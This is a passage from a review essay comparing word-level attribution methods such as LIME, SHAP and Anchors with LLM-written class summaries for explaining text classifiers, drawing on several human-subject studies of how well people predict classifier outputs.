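The simplest content for a class summary is a list of typical words. The spam-filter example in *LLMs for Explainable AI* includes "click here", "offer" and "discount". A reader with this list can quickly label many new emails, but so can a reader who has seen the same words highlighted in a dozen emails. The list doesn't help when an email uses different words, such as "a complimentary gift".

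A summary that names a topic also covers texts that express it in different words. Gajcin and colleagues extracted a rule about texts that request a weapon, and a reader can apply it to a rifle, a crossbow or a home-made bomb without having seen any of those words in an explanation. A reader who sees only "rifle" highlighted has to guess whether the classifier responds to weapons, to hunting or to that one word.

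Some of the clearest examples of explanations that cover tone and style come from people. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) asked participants to explain why certain words predict good or bad product reviews. One wrote that "completely" is an amplifier that people typically use for negative things, and another that "lasted", in the past tense, implies that the product stopped working. From the first remark, a reader would also expect "totally" and "utterly" in bad reviews, but they wouldn't from seeing only "completely" highlighted. Qu and colleagues counted only 11 such remarks among 3,447 answers.

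### A weakness for short reviews

A real classifier has a quirk like that of the invented film classifier. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) studied a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to label short phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels 89% of 50,000 full reviews from the film site IMDB. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu also made up reviews, and the model was much more likely to label negative ones positive if they were very short. One of these was "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The score for "decent" was larger than the scores for all the negative phrases combined.

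Highlights for this review would make the influence of "decent" obvious but would not show that length matters. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu offer only a hypothesis about length, which is that one slightly positive word is enough to decide the label of a very short review. Format is easier to highlight than length because exclamation marks and links are part of the text, so a method that scores them can also colour them.

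The pattern was a by-product of another experiment, in which ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA turned each review's attribution scores into a short narrative. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu used five prompts and two reviews of each of four types (positive and negative, correctly and incorrectly labelled). They report 480 runs with LIME and SHAP, although eight reviews, two methods, three LLMs and five prompts make only 240. They judged the narratives by reading them and did not test them on users.

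The narratives were generally good when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, the LLMs sometimes added their own opinions, and a prompt that forbade this only partly prevented it. Claude sometimes detected the classifier's mistake and built its narrative around the words that supported the correct label. This may be partly because the original prompts did not state the classifier's label. But when Lungu and Trăușan-Matu supplied the label, Claude corrected the part of the narrative that named it and left its account of the important words unchanged.

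Anchors caused a different problem. It lists words that are enough to secure the classifier's label, but doesn't show which way each word pushes. The list often contained "not", which could come from "not bad" or from "would not watch again", and the LLMs generally invented a direction. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu therefore left Anchors out of the main experiment. These narratives each explain a single prediction, but any method that merges them into a class summary could repeat the invented directions, and readers would have no scores to check them against.

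### Rules and exceptions

A conditional rule links a condition to a label, often with a word for how reliable the link is. For example, Menon and colleagues obtained the sentence "If twqk equal to no, then it is seldom fem" from MaNtLE on an artificial task with nonsense names. A reader can apply this rule to every input that meets the condition and can use "seldom" to judge how far to trust the result.

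Such rules usually describe a classifier that already exists. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), an LLM instead classifies documents using plain-language rules in its prompt, and users read the same rules as the explanation. The explanation therefore includes every rule in the prompt, but readers can still make wrong predictions if they interpret a rule differently from the LLM.

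Exceptions often become apparent only through comparison. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an LLM to describe groups of images from their captions. One group showed empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mention cars but not their absence. The system then found the image outside the group that best fitted the description and the image inside the group that fitted it worst, and added both captions to the prompt. The next description explicitly excluded busy city streets at night. A further revision dropped that exclusion and called the highway "uncongested" instead.

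Without that clause, a reader would expect a busy night-time road to belong to the group. Comparison also makes descriptions more specific. The LLM described a set of pictures that all contained apples as "fruit" when the prompt included only captions from the set, and as "apple" when the prompt also included captions from outside the set and the system ran five rounds of revision.

### Why "fit" predicts a bad review

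Some cues make no sense without an explanation. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" is evidence for the negative label. Qu and colleagues explain that buyers expect a part to fit, so they mention it mainly when it does not. "Problems" is evidence for the positive label because of phrases such as "no more problems". "Minutes" predicts a positive review of a car product because it usually refers to a quick installation. It predicts a negative review of a pet product because there it usually refers to how soon the product broke.

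Highlights can show that the word "fit" counts against a review, but readers have to supply the reason themselves. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted words at random and participants made up explanations for the highlights.

To study such cues, Qu and colleagues trained a classifier for each of five product categories on 200,000 Amazon reviews. The classifiers use logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The researchers then picked puzzling words from the 400 most predictive in each category. BART, a language model, helped by estimating which sentiment people would expect from a word. Its estimates for 600 words correlated closely with participants' judgements (0.91).

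In the main part of the study, 300 people each considered four puzzling words. They judged whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, because Qu and colleagues had chosen words whose removal made the classifier less accurate. Participants also listed ways in which reviewers might use the word. Fifty people had no help, and five other groups of fifty had different aids:

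- a pie chart showing how many of the reviews with the word were positive and how many negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained the word
- short phrases typical of each sentiment, such as "broke within minutes"
- the pie chart and the reviews
- the pie chart and the phrases

Without help, people identified the sentiment 50% of the time and answered both questions correctly 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows where each aid brought a statistically significant improvement.

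| Aid | Sentiment correct | Both answers correct | Valid uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When people saw only the pie chart, they accepted that a word was negative but had trouble saying why, and they did not find the chart especially helpful or trustworthy. The phrases explained why the word was negative. None of the aids made people more confident in their answers.

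These results support including both reasons and frequencies in a class summary, but only indirectly. Participants read phrases that an algorithm had picked from the training reviews, not an LLM-written summary, and they judged single words instead of predicting labels for whole reviews.

Explaining why a word is a cue can even mislead readers about the classifier. These classifiers consider each word separately, so "fit" counts against a review that praises "a perfect fit" just as it counts against a complaint. A reader who has learned that buyers mention fit when it is bad would expect the praise to count in the review's favor. The explanation is true of the reviewers, but simply highlighting "fit" in red would better show how the classifier treats the word.

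### Where the classifier goes wrong

A text about known errors names a type of input and gives the classifier's accuracy on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. To predict the classifier's label from such a text, readers need to know the correct label. Suppose a classifier sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and correctly labels only 20% of those with more than three exclamation marks. A reader who can tell that one of these reviews is genuine should predict "fake", but the text doesn't help a reader who can't tell.

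Cabrera and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues gave people texts about an AI's errors and measured joint accuracy, which is how often a person gets the right answer with the AI's help. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so neither study shows whether the texts help people predict a classifier's answers.

Cabrera and colleagues assigned 225 people to three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone and another saw an AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, for two types of input the AI often got wrong, a sentence giving its accuracy on that type. The AI was a mock-up set to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary inputs, two of five inputs of one weak type and one of five of the other. For hotel reviews, the weak types were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three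 exclamation marks.

On hotel reviews and birds, people with the AI and the sentences did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better overall than people who had only the AI. Within the weak spots, the sentences clearly helped with only one pair of woodpecker species. Cabrera and colleagues attribute part of the overall gain to people relying more on the AI for ordinary inputs.

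Participants did surprisingly poorly on hotel reviews, scoring on average below the 73% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. Because there were only two labels, they could have scored 87% (26 of 30) by reversing the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared and accepting it otherwise. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

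Mozannar and colleagues tested LLM-written descriptions with real AI systems. Each description covers a group of inputs on which people should either use the AI's answer or ignore it. In training, participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the group's description and accuracy figures. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model.

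| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, after training | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, but it is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. A shorter session without descriptions, using groups found by another method, led to 80.4% accuracy, and the standard error of each figure is more than a point. Training made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate on these than people working alone, and that its one-sentence explanations often already expressed uncertainty.

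### Weights, thresholds, interactions and frequencies

Describing a classifier's behaviour in prose usually means leaving out numbers. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu told the LLMs to omit all attribution scores, partly because the LLMs handled them badly. In one narrative that did include scores, ChatGPT named a phrase with a score of −0.174 as the strongest influence towards the negative label, then mentioned another phrase about twice as strong. Readers could spot this mistake only because the scores were included.

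Weights matter most when cues conflict. A reader who knows only that softening words raise the score and complaints lower it can't tell which will have the larger effect in "A rather dull film."

Thresholds also become vague. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu call reviews of fewer than 50 words "very short" and those of 51 to 150 words "short". They say in one place that the classifier's bias affects short reviews and in another that it affects very short ones, so it is unclear what to predict for an 80-word review. Numbers in the text can also be inaccurate. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, the true cut-off was 1,014 and MaNtLE's was 1,020.

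Class summaries can leave out interactions, where one cue matters only in combination with another. Menon and colleagues found that MaNtLE's sentences seldom joined two conditions, even though it was trained on many rules that did. When it dropped one of two required conditions, it also added that the label "definitely" follows. For the film classifier, this would be like saying "short reviews are definitely positive", which is wrong for every short, harsh review. Word scores also lose interactions.

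Finally, prose summaries rarely include how often a rule holds. "Usually" could mean 60% of the time or 95%. If a classifier labels 60% of all reviews positive and 60% of short reviews positive, knowing that a review is short doesn't help a user predict its label, but "short reviews are usually positive" sounds informative. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu give no rate for their short-review pattern. If their precision and recall figures refer to the positive label, as is usual, the classifier wrongly labelled about 3,500 positive reviews negative and about 2,000 negative reviews positive. The pattern could still hold, because most IMDB reviews are longer, but a user who took it for the classifier's main fault would be wrong about most of its errors.

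A few numbers can supply much of what a class summary leaves out. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light study saw a card showing that the AI was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four and 86% with none. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) presents a system for image classifiers in which an LLM converts a user's question into a database query over many stored local explanations. The system then answers in plain language with the relevant statistics.

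## The case for class summaries

To predict how a classifier will label a new review, a user needs a rule that covers that review. Highlighted words only account for reviews that the classifier has already labelled, so the user has to work out the rule alone. Someone who studies the invented film classifier through sixteen highlighted reviews must notice that complaints count for little in some of them, then that those reviews are short, and then guess that the shortness matters. A class summary can state directly that complaints count for little in short reviews. It can also describe patterns such as length or tone, which are not properties of any single word.

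Researchers argue for class-level explanations in different ways. Menon and colleagues say that people who design classifiers have trouble finding systematic faults when each explanation covers one example. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) argue that LIME and SHAP scores do not show how features interact or give patients a complete picture of how the system works. Martí-Pérez and colleagues argue that readers who see only example curves have to infer what the curves of a class have in common, whereas they can remember and apply a written rule without memorizing pictures.

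The argument relies on two factual claims. The first is that people generalize badly from a few highlights, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The second is that people predict better when given the rule in words, but hardly anyone has tested this on text.

### Generalizing from a few highlights

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how well a rule drawn from highlights holds across a dataset. They computed a SHAP score for every word, using a neural network trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one positive sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader would probably conclude from this that strongly positive words get high scores and that the classifier ignores stop words (common function words such as "for" and "the").

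To check such conclusions, Zhou and his co-authors rewrite them as rules with explicit ranges. The conclusion about positive words becomes "words more positive than 'memorable' score between 0.48 and 1", where the dataset's own ratings determine how positive a word is. For a rule with a fixed range $b$, they compute three quantities:

$$\text{coverage}=\Pr[a(u)=1]$$

$$\text{validity}=\Pr[e(u)\in b\mid a(u)=1],\qquad \text{sharpness}=1-\Pr[e(v)\in b]$$

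Here $u$ and $v$ are words drawn at random from the data, $e(u)$ is the SHAP score of $u$, and $a(u)$ is 1 if the rule applies to $u$ and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often the rule is right about them. Sharpness is low when the range is so wide that most words would fall into it anyway.

The rule about positive words covers 1.6% of words and is correct for 3.1% of those. Making it correct 90% of the time requires widening its range to −0.01 to 1, which includes the scores of about 71% of all words in the data. The rule that stop words score within 0.05 of zero holds 64% of the time. The positive-word rule probably fails partly because SHAP scores must add up to the total change in the classifier's output. "Memorable" can score 0.48 when it is the only praise in a sentence, but when a sentence contains three words of praise, the total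 is split among them.

Looking at more highlights did not help much. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of deriving rules from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. With ten sentences, only one rule was right more than 80% of the time, and it was about stop words. Recording a separate range for every word seen in 30 sentences produced more than 500 rules, which still covered less than 60% of the words in new sentences. Similar words often had very different ranges.

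A second experiment shows why it helps to describe patterns that involve more than one word. The classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing, so a word's effect depends on whether it appears in both questions. Zhou and colleagues wrote eleven rules, some of which treat matching and non-matching words separately. On new pairs of questions, the rules covered every word and were correct for 90% of them. More than 2,000 ranges for individual words, about equally sharp overall, covered 82% of the words and were correct for 84% of those.

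These experiments had no human participants. Because the rules predict scores rather than labels, the 3.1% looks worse than it is for a user. A reader who expects "charming" to score at least 0.48 will still correctly predict that "A charming film" is positive if the true score is 0.30. The experiments also show how hard it is to generalize about a classifier. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules for the film-review classifier. The rules held for about 89% of words, while ranges of the same width would fit around 74% by chance. If careful experts with hundreds of sentences get only this far, a two-sentence class summary will also be crude. An LLM that reads ten reviews can overgeneralize just as a person can, so a class summary has an advantage only if somebody has checked it against many more inputs.

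Experiments with people support the claim that seeing highlights on a few texts does little to help users predict a classifier's outputs on new ones. Hase and Bansal found that none of the five explanation methods they tested clearly improved such predictions for text. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants predicted the outputs of detectors, which are classifiers that label a text as written by a person or by a machine. Their accuracy fell by 13.12% after they saw LIME explanations (p = 0.006). It improved slightly with SHAP and Anchors, but these improvements were not statistically significant.

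### The missing comparison

If highlights transfer badly, the obvious next experiment is to give some people highlighted reviews and others LLM-written class summaries, and have everyone predict a text classifier's labels. A limited search found no such study. The experiment by Gajcin and colleagues comes close, but its LLM-written rules and word-based tree were both class-level, so it did not test highlights on single texts.

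The remaining evidence comes from experiments that resemble the missing one in some respects. They are hard to interpret because class summaries differ from highlights in two ways at once. One is scope, meaning whether the explanation is about one prediction or a whole class, and the other is format, meaning prose or scores. The other two combinations are also possible:

| | One prediction | Whole class |
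|---|---|---|
| Scores | Highlighted words in one review | A list of the words with the largest weights for each label |
| Prose | A sentence on why one review got its label | A class summary |

If people predicted better with class summaries than with highlights, the reason could be that the summaries cover the whole class or that people find sentences easier to use than scores. If covering the whole class were the only reason, a list of weighted words for the class would be enough, and no LLM would be needed.

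Menon and colleagues' human study changed both at once. The classifiers use five facts about a person, such as education, to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the study, 23 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the classifiers' labels before and after reading explanations. The explanations were LIME scores, Anchors rules or sentences from MaNtLE, the small language model that writes if-then rules. LIME and Anchors could call the classifier as often as they normally do, unlike in the automated comparison.

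The headline result favours MaNtLE. Predictions improved in 46% of cases after workers read its sentences, compared with 15% for LIME and 19% for Anchors. They got worse in 19% of cases with MaNtLE, 38% with LIME and 31% with Anchors. The average accuracies are less impressive:

| Explanation | Altered rows, before | Altered rows, after | New rows, before | New rows, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
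| LIME | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 56.9% |
| Anchors | 63.1% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| MaNtLE | 53.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% | 67.7% |

On altered rows, which test counterfactual simulation, MaNtLE's readers gained seven points from a start near chance. LIME's readers got worse but still finished well ahead. Both changes may partly reflect regression to the mean, since people who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time whatever they read in between, and those who start high tend to fall back. Menon and colleagues warn against comparing the three groups' raw accuracies because the workers' starting levels differed.

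The forward test on new rows is easier to interpret, at least for MaNtLE and Anchors, whose readers started at similar levels. MaNtLE's readers gained 1.6 points and Anchors' readers lost 3.9, which are tiny differences. The percentages of improved cases match 12, 4 and 5 out of 26, and the accuracies fit 130 answers per cell. If those counts are right, MaNtLE's gain amounts to two answers.

The sentences were also unrepresentative of MaNtLE's output, because a real user would see weaker rules too. In a pilot study, workers had struggled with words like "certainly" and given lower ratings to rules worded with less certainty. Menon and colleagues therefore replaced such words with percentages and used only rules stated to hold at least 85% of the time. They took the percentages from a fixed conversion table ("certainly" becomes 95%) and did not measure them on the classifiers.

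Anchors rules have the same if-then form as MaNtLE's sentences, but they are local and may apply to very few other rows. People who read them did no better than those who saw LIME scores, so writing an explanation as a rule does not seem to be enough to improve on scores. The number of rows an explanation covers may matter more, but with so few workers this is little more than a guess.

### Changing the scope

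The closest human evidence on text comes from an experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), where every explanation consisted of words and weights. Two classifiers, BERT (90% accurate) and a linear model that adds up one weight per word (88% accurate), labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so they have few preconceptions about what a classifier might respond to.

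The 173 participants each spent about 90 minutes on 30 reviews. For each review, they read the text, guessed the classifier's label, and had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence or change its answer. The edits had to leave the guest's experience unchanged, so participants could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a rude receptionist. The screen showed the classifier's new output after each edit. On the 20 training reviews, it also showed highlights, which updated with the text. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants did not have to remember everything until the end.

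Five groups worked with BERT. One had no explanation, and two saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews, and it gave the same label as BERT on 88% of them. Its weights are the same in every review, so a word that is red in one review is red in all of them. Both groups saw highlights based on these weights, and one also had a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. The table combines training and test reviews for participants' guesses of the labels, but uses only test reviews for the edits.

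| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitating model's highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitating model's highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Participants with the word lists flipped more test reviews than those without an explanation. Arora and colleagues estimate the difference at 18.7 points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). For the imitating model's highlights alone, they estimate 7.3 points, with an interval that just includes zero. LIME and integrated gradients brought no improvement on test reviews, even though participants paid attention to the highlights, editing highlighted words far more often than chance would predict.

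The successful groups differed from the others in the scope of their explanations, which gave each word a single meaning for the classifier as a whole. The lists also added words that may never have appeared in the reviews participants read, and about one edit in five used a word from the lists. Format can't explain the groups' success, because none of the groups read prose. Participants learned more from a linear model than from two methods that work directly on BERT, even though the linear model disagrees with BERT on 12% of labels.

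But none of the explanations helped people predict labels, which is what a user of a classifier usually needs. The group with the word lists did slightly worse than the group without an explanation, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +3.6 points. Arora and colleagues think editing is easier because a participant needs only one word that works to lower the classifier's confidence, but has to weigh everything in the review to predict a label. If they are right, a class summary that names a few cues could make someone good at fooling a classifier without making them much better at predicting its labels.

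For participants who worked with the original linear model, the highlights showed the classifier's own weights, so the explanation was about as faithful as possible. Yet these participants guessed 54.5% of labels correctly with the highlights and 53.1% without them, although the average participant in the study saw the outputs for about 225 versions of the reviews. A class summary would be easier to remember than hundreds of weights, but it would have to omit most of them, and the label may depend on those it omits.

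Sivaprasad and colleagues kept the format constant in a different way by writing local and global explanations in the same kind of prose. Their classifiers are small decision trees that use medical records to predict whether a patient is at high risk of coronary heart disease. A program turned the trees into sentences using fixed templates, without an LLM. For the invented patient Mr Bender, the local text says that his risk is high because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount, even if he does not smoke heavily and his cholesterol is not high. The global text lists all four of the tree's rules for high risk and adds that he meets the fourth.

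The analysis covers 49 people, each of whom read one SHAP list, two local texts and two global ones. They rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, and ticked the features they thought the model used. An error score of 0 means they ticked exactly the right features.

| Measure (0 to 1) | SHAP list | Local text, easy | Local text, hard | Global text, easy | Global text, hard |
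|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding of other cases | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rated as too wordy | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Error in naming the features | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

People felt only slightly better able to predict other cases after reading the global texts, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also made significantly more errors in naming the features. This seems to count against class-level text, but the scoring made the task harder for global texts. Readers of a local text had to name only the features that decided the patient's case, while readers of a global text had to name every feature in the tree. For example, someone who read the global text about Mr Bender and ticked only the four features in his rule would have made an error by omitting HDL cholesterol, which appears in another rule.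 The experiment also used a different tree for each of the four texts and did not ask anyone to predict a new patient's risk.

Participants' preferences differed widely, which the averages don't show. Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped participants by their answers and found that 11 strongly preferred local texts, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and the other 22 leaned slightly towards global ones.

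In the harder texts, the phrase "even if" introduced a feature that counted against the label, and about half of the participants or more failed to tick that feature. They apparently took "even if he does not smoke heavily" to mean that smoking was irrelevant, although the tree checks smoking first and heavy smoking alone is enough for a high-risk label. Class summaries that mention exceptions may therefore need plainer wording, such as "heavy smokers always get the label high risk".

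### Changing the format

The same study includes a small test of format. Sivaprasad and colleagues derived the SHAP list and the easier local text from the same tree. Both explain a single prediction, the first as a ranked list of features and the second as a sentence. The sentence did slightly better on rated understanding (0.71 against 0.66) and on errors (0.07 against 0.12), but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone saw the SHAP list first, when the task was still unfamiliar, which may explain some of the difference.

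Armgaan and colleagues found a much clearer preference for text, though they compared it with drawings rather than scores. They asked 60 people with a background in computing or engineering five questions each about graph neural networks. For each question, participants saw a class explained by a written rule and by a drawing of part of the network, and chose the one that better helped them understand the model. They chose the text in 200 of 300 cases, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing.

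Both explanations were class-level, so scope can't explain the preference. Armgaan and colleagues also tried to keep the content equal. GnnXemplar's rules normally mention a node's features, such as keywords in a paper, which a drawing can't easily show, so they generated the survey's rules without them. In one question, they used a small, simple drawing to test whether people would still choose text. The vote was closest on that question, at 36 to 24, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that people choose text mainly when the picture is complicated. A review with two or three coloured words is simple, so the preference for text may not carry over to highlights.

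The survey may also have steered people towards text. Before choosing, participants read a list of points to consider, and the first was whether the explanation would apply to all nodes in the class. A drawing of a few connected nodes looks like a single example, even if it stands for a general pattern. More importantly, participants did not predict any labels, so the study measured their preferences without testing which format they can use.

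### Adding rules to examples

Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested the central step of the argument most directly. They asked 20 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, to predict a classifier's labels on two time-series datasets. For each dataset, participants saw three typical curves per class and then classified ten new curves. Each participant also had written rules for one dataset but not the other, and the order varied between groups.

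| Measure | Curves only | Curves and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy, both datasets | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Confidence (1 to 5), ECG200 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Across both datasets, people scored 7.7 points higher with the rules. Thirteen people did better on the dataset they had rules for, three did worse and four did equally well (p = 0.017). Since each person's two scores come from different datasets, the difference between them also reflects which dataset that person found easier. Varying which dataset came with rules evens this out over the group, but only roughly with 20 people.

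Nearly all of the gain came from Chinatown, where the reader only has to check whether the curve starts close to zero or starts higher and then dips. Supporters say a class summary should work this way, so that the reader doesn't have to find the difference alone. Applying the ECG200 rules takes more judgement, for example about whether a curve recovers slowly or quickly after an early valley. In interviews, participants complained more about the rules' vagueness on borderline curves than about their length.

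On ECG200, reading the rules raised people's accuracy by only 2.3 points but their confidence by almost one and a half points on a five-point scale. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that raising confidence much more than accuracy could be dangerous where the stakes are high. A class summary that helps with an easy classifier may therefore do harm with a difficult one, and users may not be able to tell which kind they have.

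The participants also read better rules than a typical user would get. GPT-5.1 wrote three sets for each dataset, and the researchers used the one that scored best with an LLM reader. Participants used to reading time-series plots did better on the task (a correlation of 0.51), while experience with machine learning made no noticeable difference.

Both groups on Chinatown had class-level material, so scope doesn't explain the gain. Only one group had the rules, which were written in prose and also gave extra information. Coloured marks on the important parts of the example curves might have worked just as well, because they would also have drawn attention to the start of the curve. Most participants said they preferred the curves and rules together to the rules alone. A text version of this experiment would give every group the same labelled reviews, then add highlights for one group and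 class summaries for another.

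## The case for word-level attribution

An LLM writes a class summary from a sample of labelled texts, and may add claims about the subject that come from its training rather than from those texts. Such outside information is less likely to affect word scores, because LIME and SHAP calculate them from the classifier's outputs. Anyone who can run the classifier can also test a score by deleting the word and checking how the output changes.

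Word-level scores also explain individual classifications. Suppose someone writes the review "A rather dull film." and wants to know why a website classified it as positive. The class summary describes only the general pattern, while the highlights identify "rather" as the word responsible for this review's label. If the reviewer removes it, the label changes. The reviewer doesn't need to predict how the classifier will label the next review, so a poor result in a forward simulation test is no argument against showing them highlights.

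Word scores may also reveal a cue that a written summary would leave out. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by the word "Posting" in the message headers. An LLM comparing the two sets of posts could write at length about belief and scripture, and its summary would look complete without mentioning the headers. LLMs could plausibly leave out such cues, but none of the experiments below tested this.

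### Deleting the words with the highest scores

If a score is right, deleting a high-scoring word should change the classifier's output a lot. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, turned this idea into a correlation:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}w_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_S)\Bigr)$$

Here $w_i$ is the score of word $i$ in the text $x$, $S$ is a group of words, and $x_S$ is the text with those words changed. The correlation is high when the groups with the largest total scores also change the output most. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.92 for LIME and 0.02 for random scores. But the classifier was linear, so deleting a word has much the same effect in any review, and a single number per word is enough for an explanation.

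Language models are harder to explain. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth explained three detectors that use language models to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. In texts of 50 to 150 words, they masked up to ten of the words that each explanation method marked as important. The table shows how far the detectors' accuracy fell on texts they had labelled correctly before the masking, along with the results of two further tests.

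| Source of the scores | Fall in accuracy after masking (points) | Important words from the expected source | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 51.2 | 56.5% | −0.17 |
| LIME | 46.9 | 54.6% | 0.14 |
| Anchors | 28.3 | 58.9% | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 50.4 | 69.2% | 0.70 |

Masking ten random words lowered the detectors' accuracy as much as masking the ten with the highest scores. This may reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the scores. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that missing words might themselves be a cue for these detectors. If the detectors labelled every text with missing words as human, accuracy would fall by about 50 points whichever words were masked, because about half of the texts came from ChatGPT.

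For the next column, the researchers shuffled sentences from human and ChatGPT texts into new documents, instead of deleting words, and recorded each detector's label. If a detector labels such a document as ChatGPT's, the word that an explanation ranks as most important should come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. SHAP passed this test significantly more often than random scores did. LIME did not, so its highlights may have contained little information about these detectors.

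In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) ran a deletion test on counter speech (replies that oppose hateful comments). When they removed the four highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) from each text, the classifier's probability usually barely changed. LIME came closest to the expected pattern, ahead of integrated gradients and GlobEnc, a method that follows information through the layers of a network. Böck and colleagues suggest that the remaining words often carry the same meaning. For example, deleting one swearword changes little if a comment contains several.

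Even a correctly calculated score can fail the test. SHAP gives "dull" a score of −0.15 in the invented review, so a user would expect the probability to rise from 0.70 to 0.85 if the word were removed. It stays at 0.70, because the score averages over contexts and "dull" has no effect next to "rather". The user therefore can't tell from a failed test whether the score is wrong or the word's effect depends on its neighbours. And a user who can run the classifier on an edited review doesn't need scores to learn the effect of the edit.

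### Scores that change between runs

LIME randomly samples altered copies of a text, so two runs on the same text can highlight different words. Schoenegger and colleagues explained each text five times and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. LIME scored 0.14. The version of SHAP they used does not sample randomly and gave identical scores every time for two of the three detectors. SHAP's average agreement was below 1 because the third detector's own output varies.

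Part of LIME's instability comes from the limited number of copies it uses. Schoenegger and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text for two detectors and 500 for the third, to match SHAP's running time. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many. For the slowest detector, one explanation already took about seven minutes, so halving the error would increase that to nearly half an hour.

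Cesarini and colleagues, by contrast, found LIME perfectly stable when they changed the random seed. Their linear classifier is easier to explain, though, and their measure is lenient, since random scores reached 0.46 on it. Instability is therefore a serious problem for LIME on complicated classifiers, but word scores in general don't have to be unstable.

A word's score can also change when other words in the text change. Schoenegger and colleagues replaced one word in a text with new wording that left the detector's label the same, then compared the scores of all the other words before and after. For the two detectors with stable outputs, agreement was 0.90 and 0.81 with SHAP and 0.48 and 0.44 with LIME. Some of this change may be legitimate, because texts that seem alike to a reader can differ in ways that affect a detector.

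LLM-written text can have this problem too. The rules that Martí-Pérez and colleagues obtained for heart traces changed in meaning from run to run.

### What participants could see

Four studies tested whether attribution scores help people predict a classifier's output. One of these, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), compared LIME with SHAP on housing records instead of text. The studies also differ in whether people saw an explanation of the same item they had to predict.

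| Study | Data | Participants | Items to predict |
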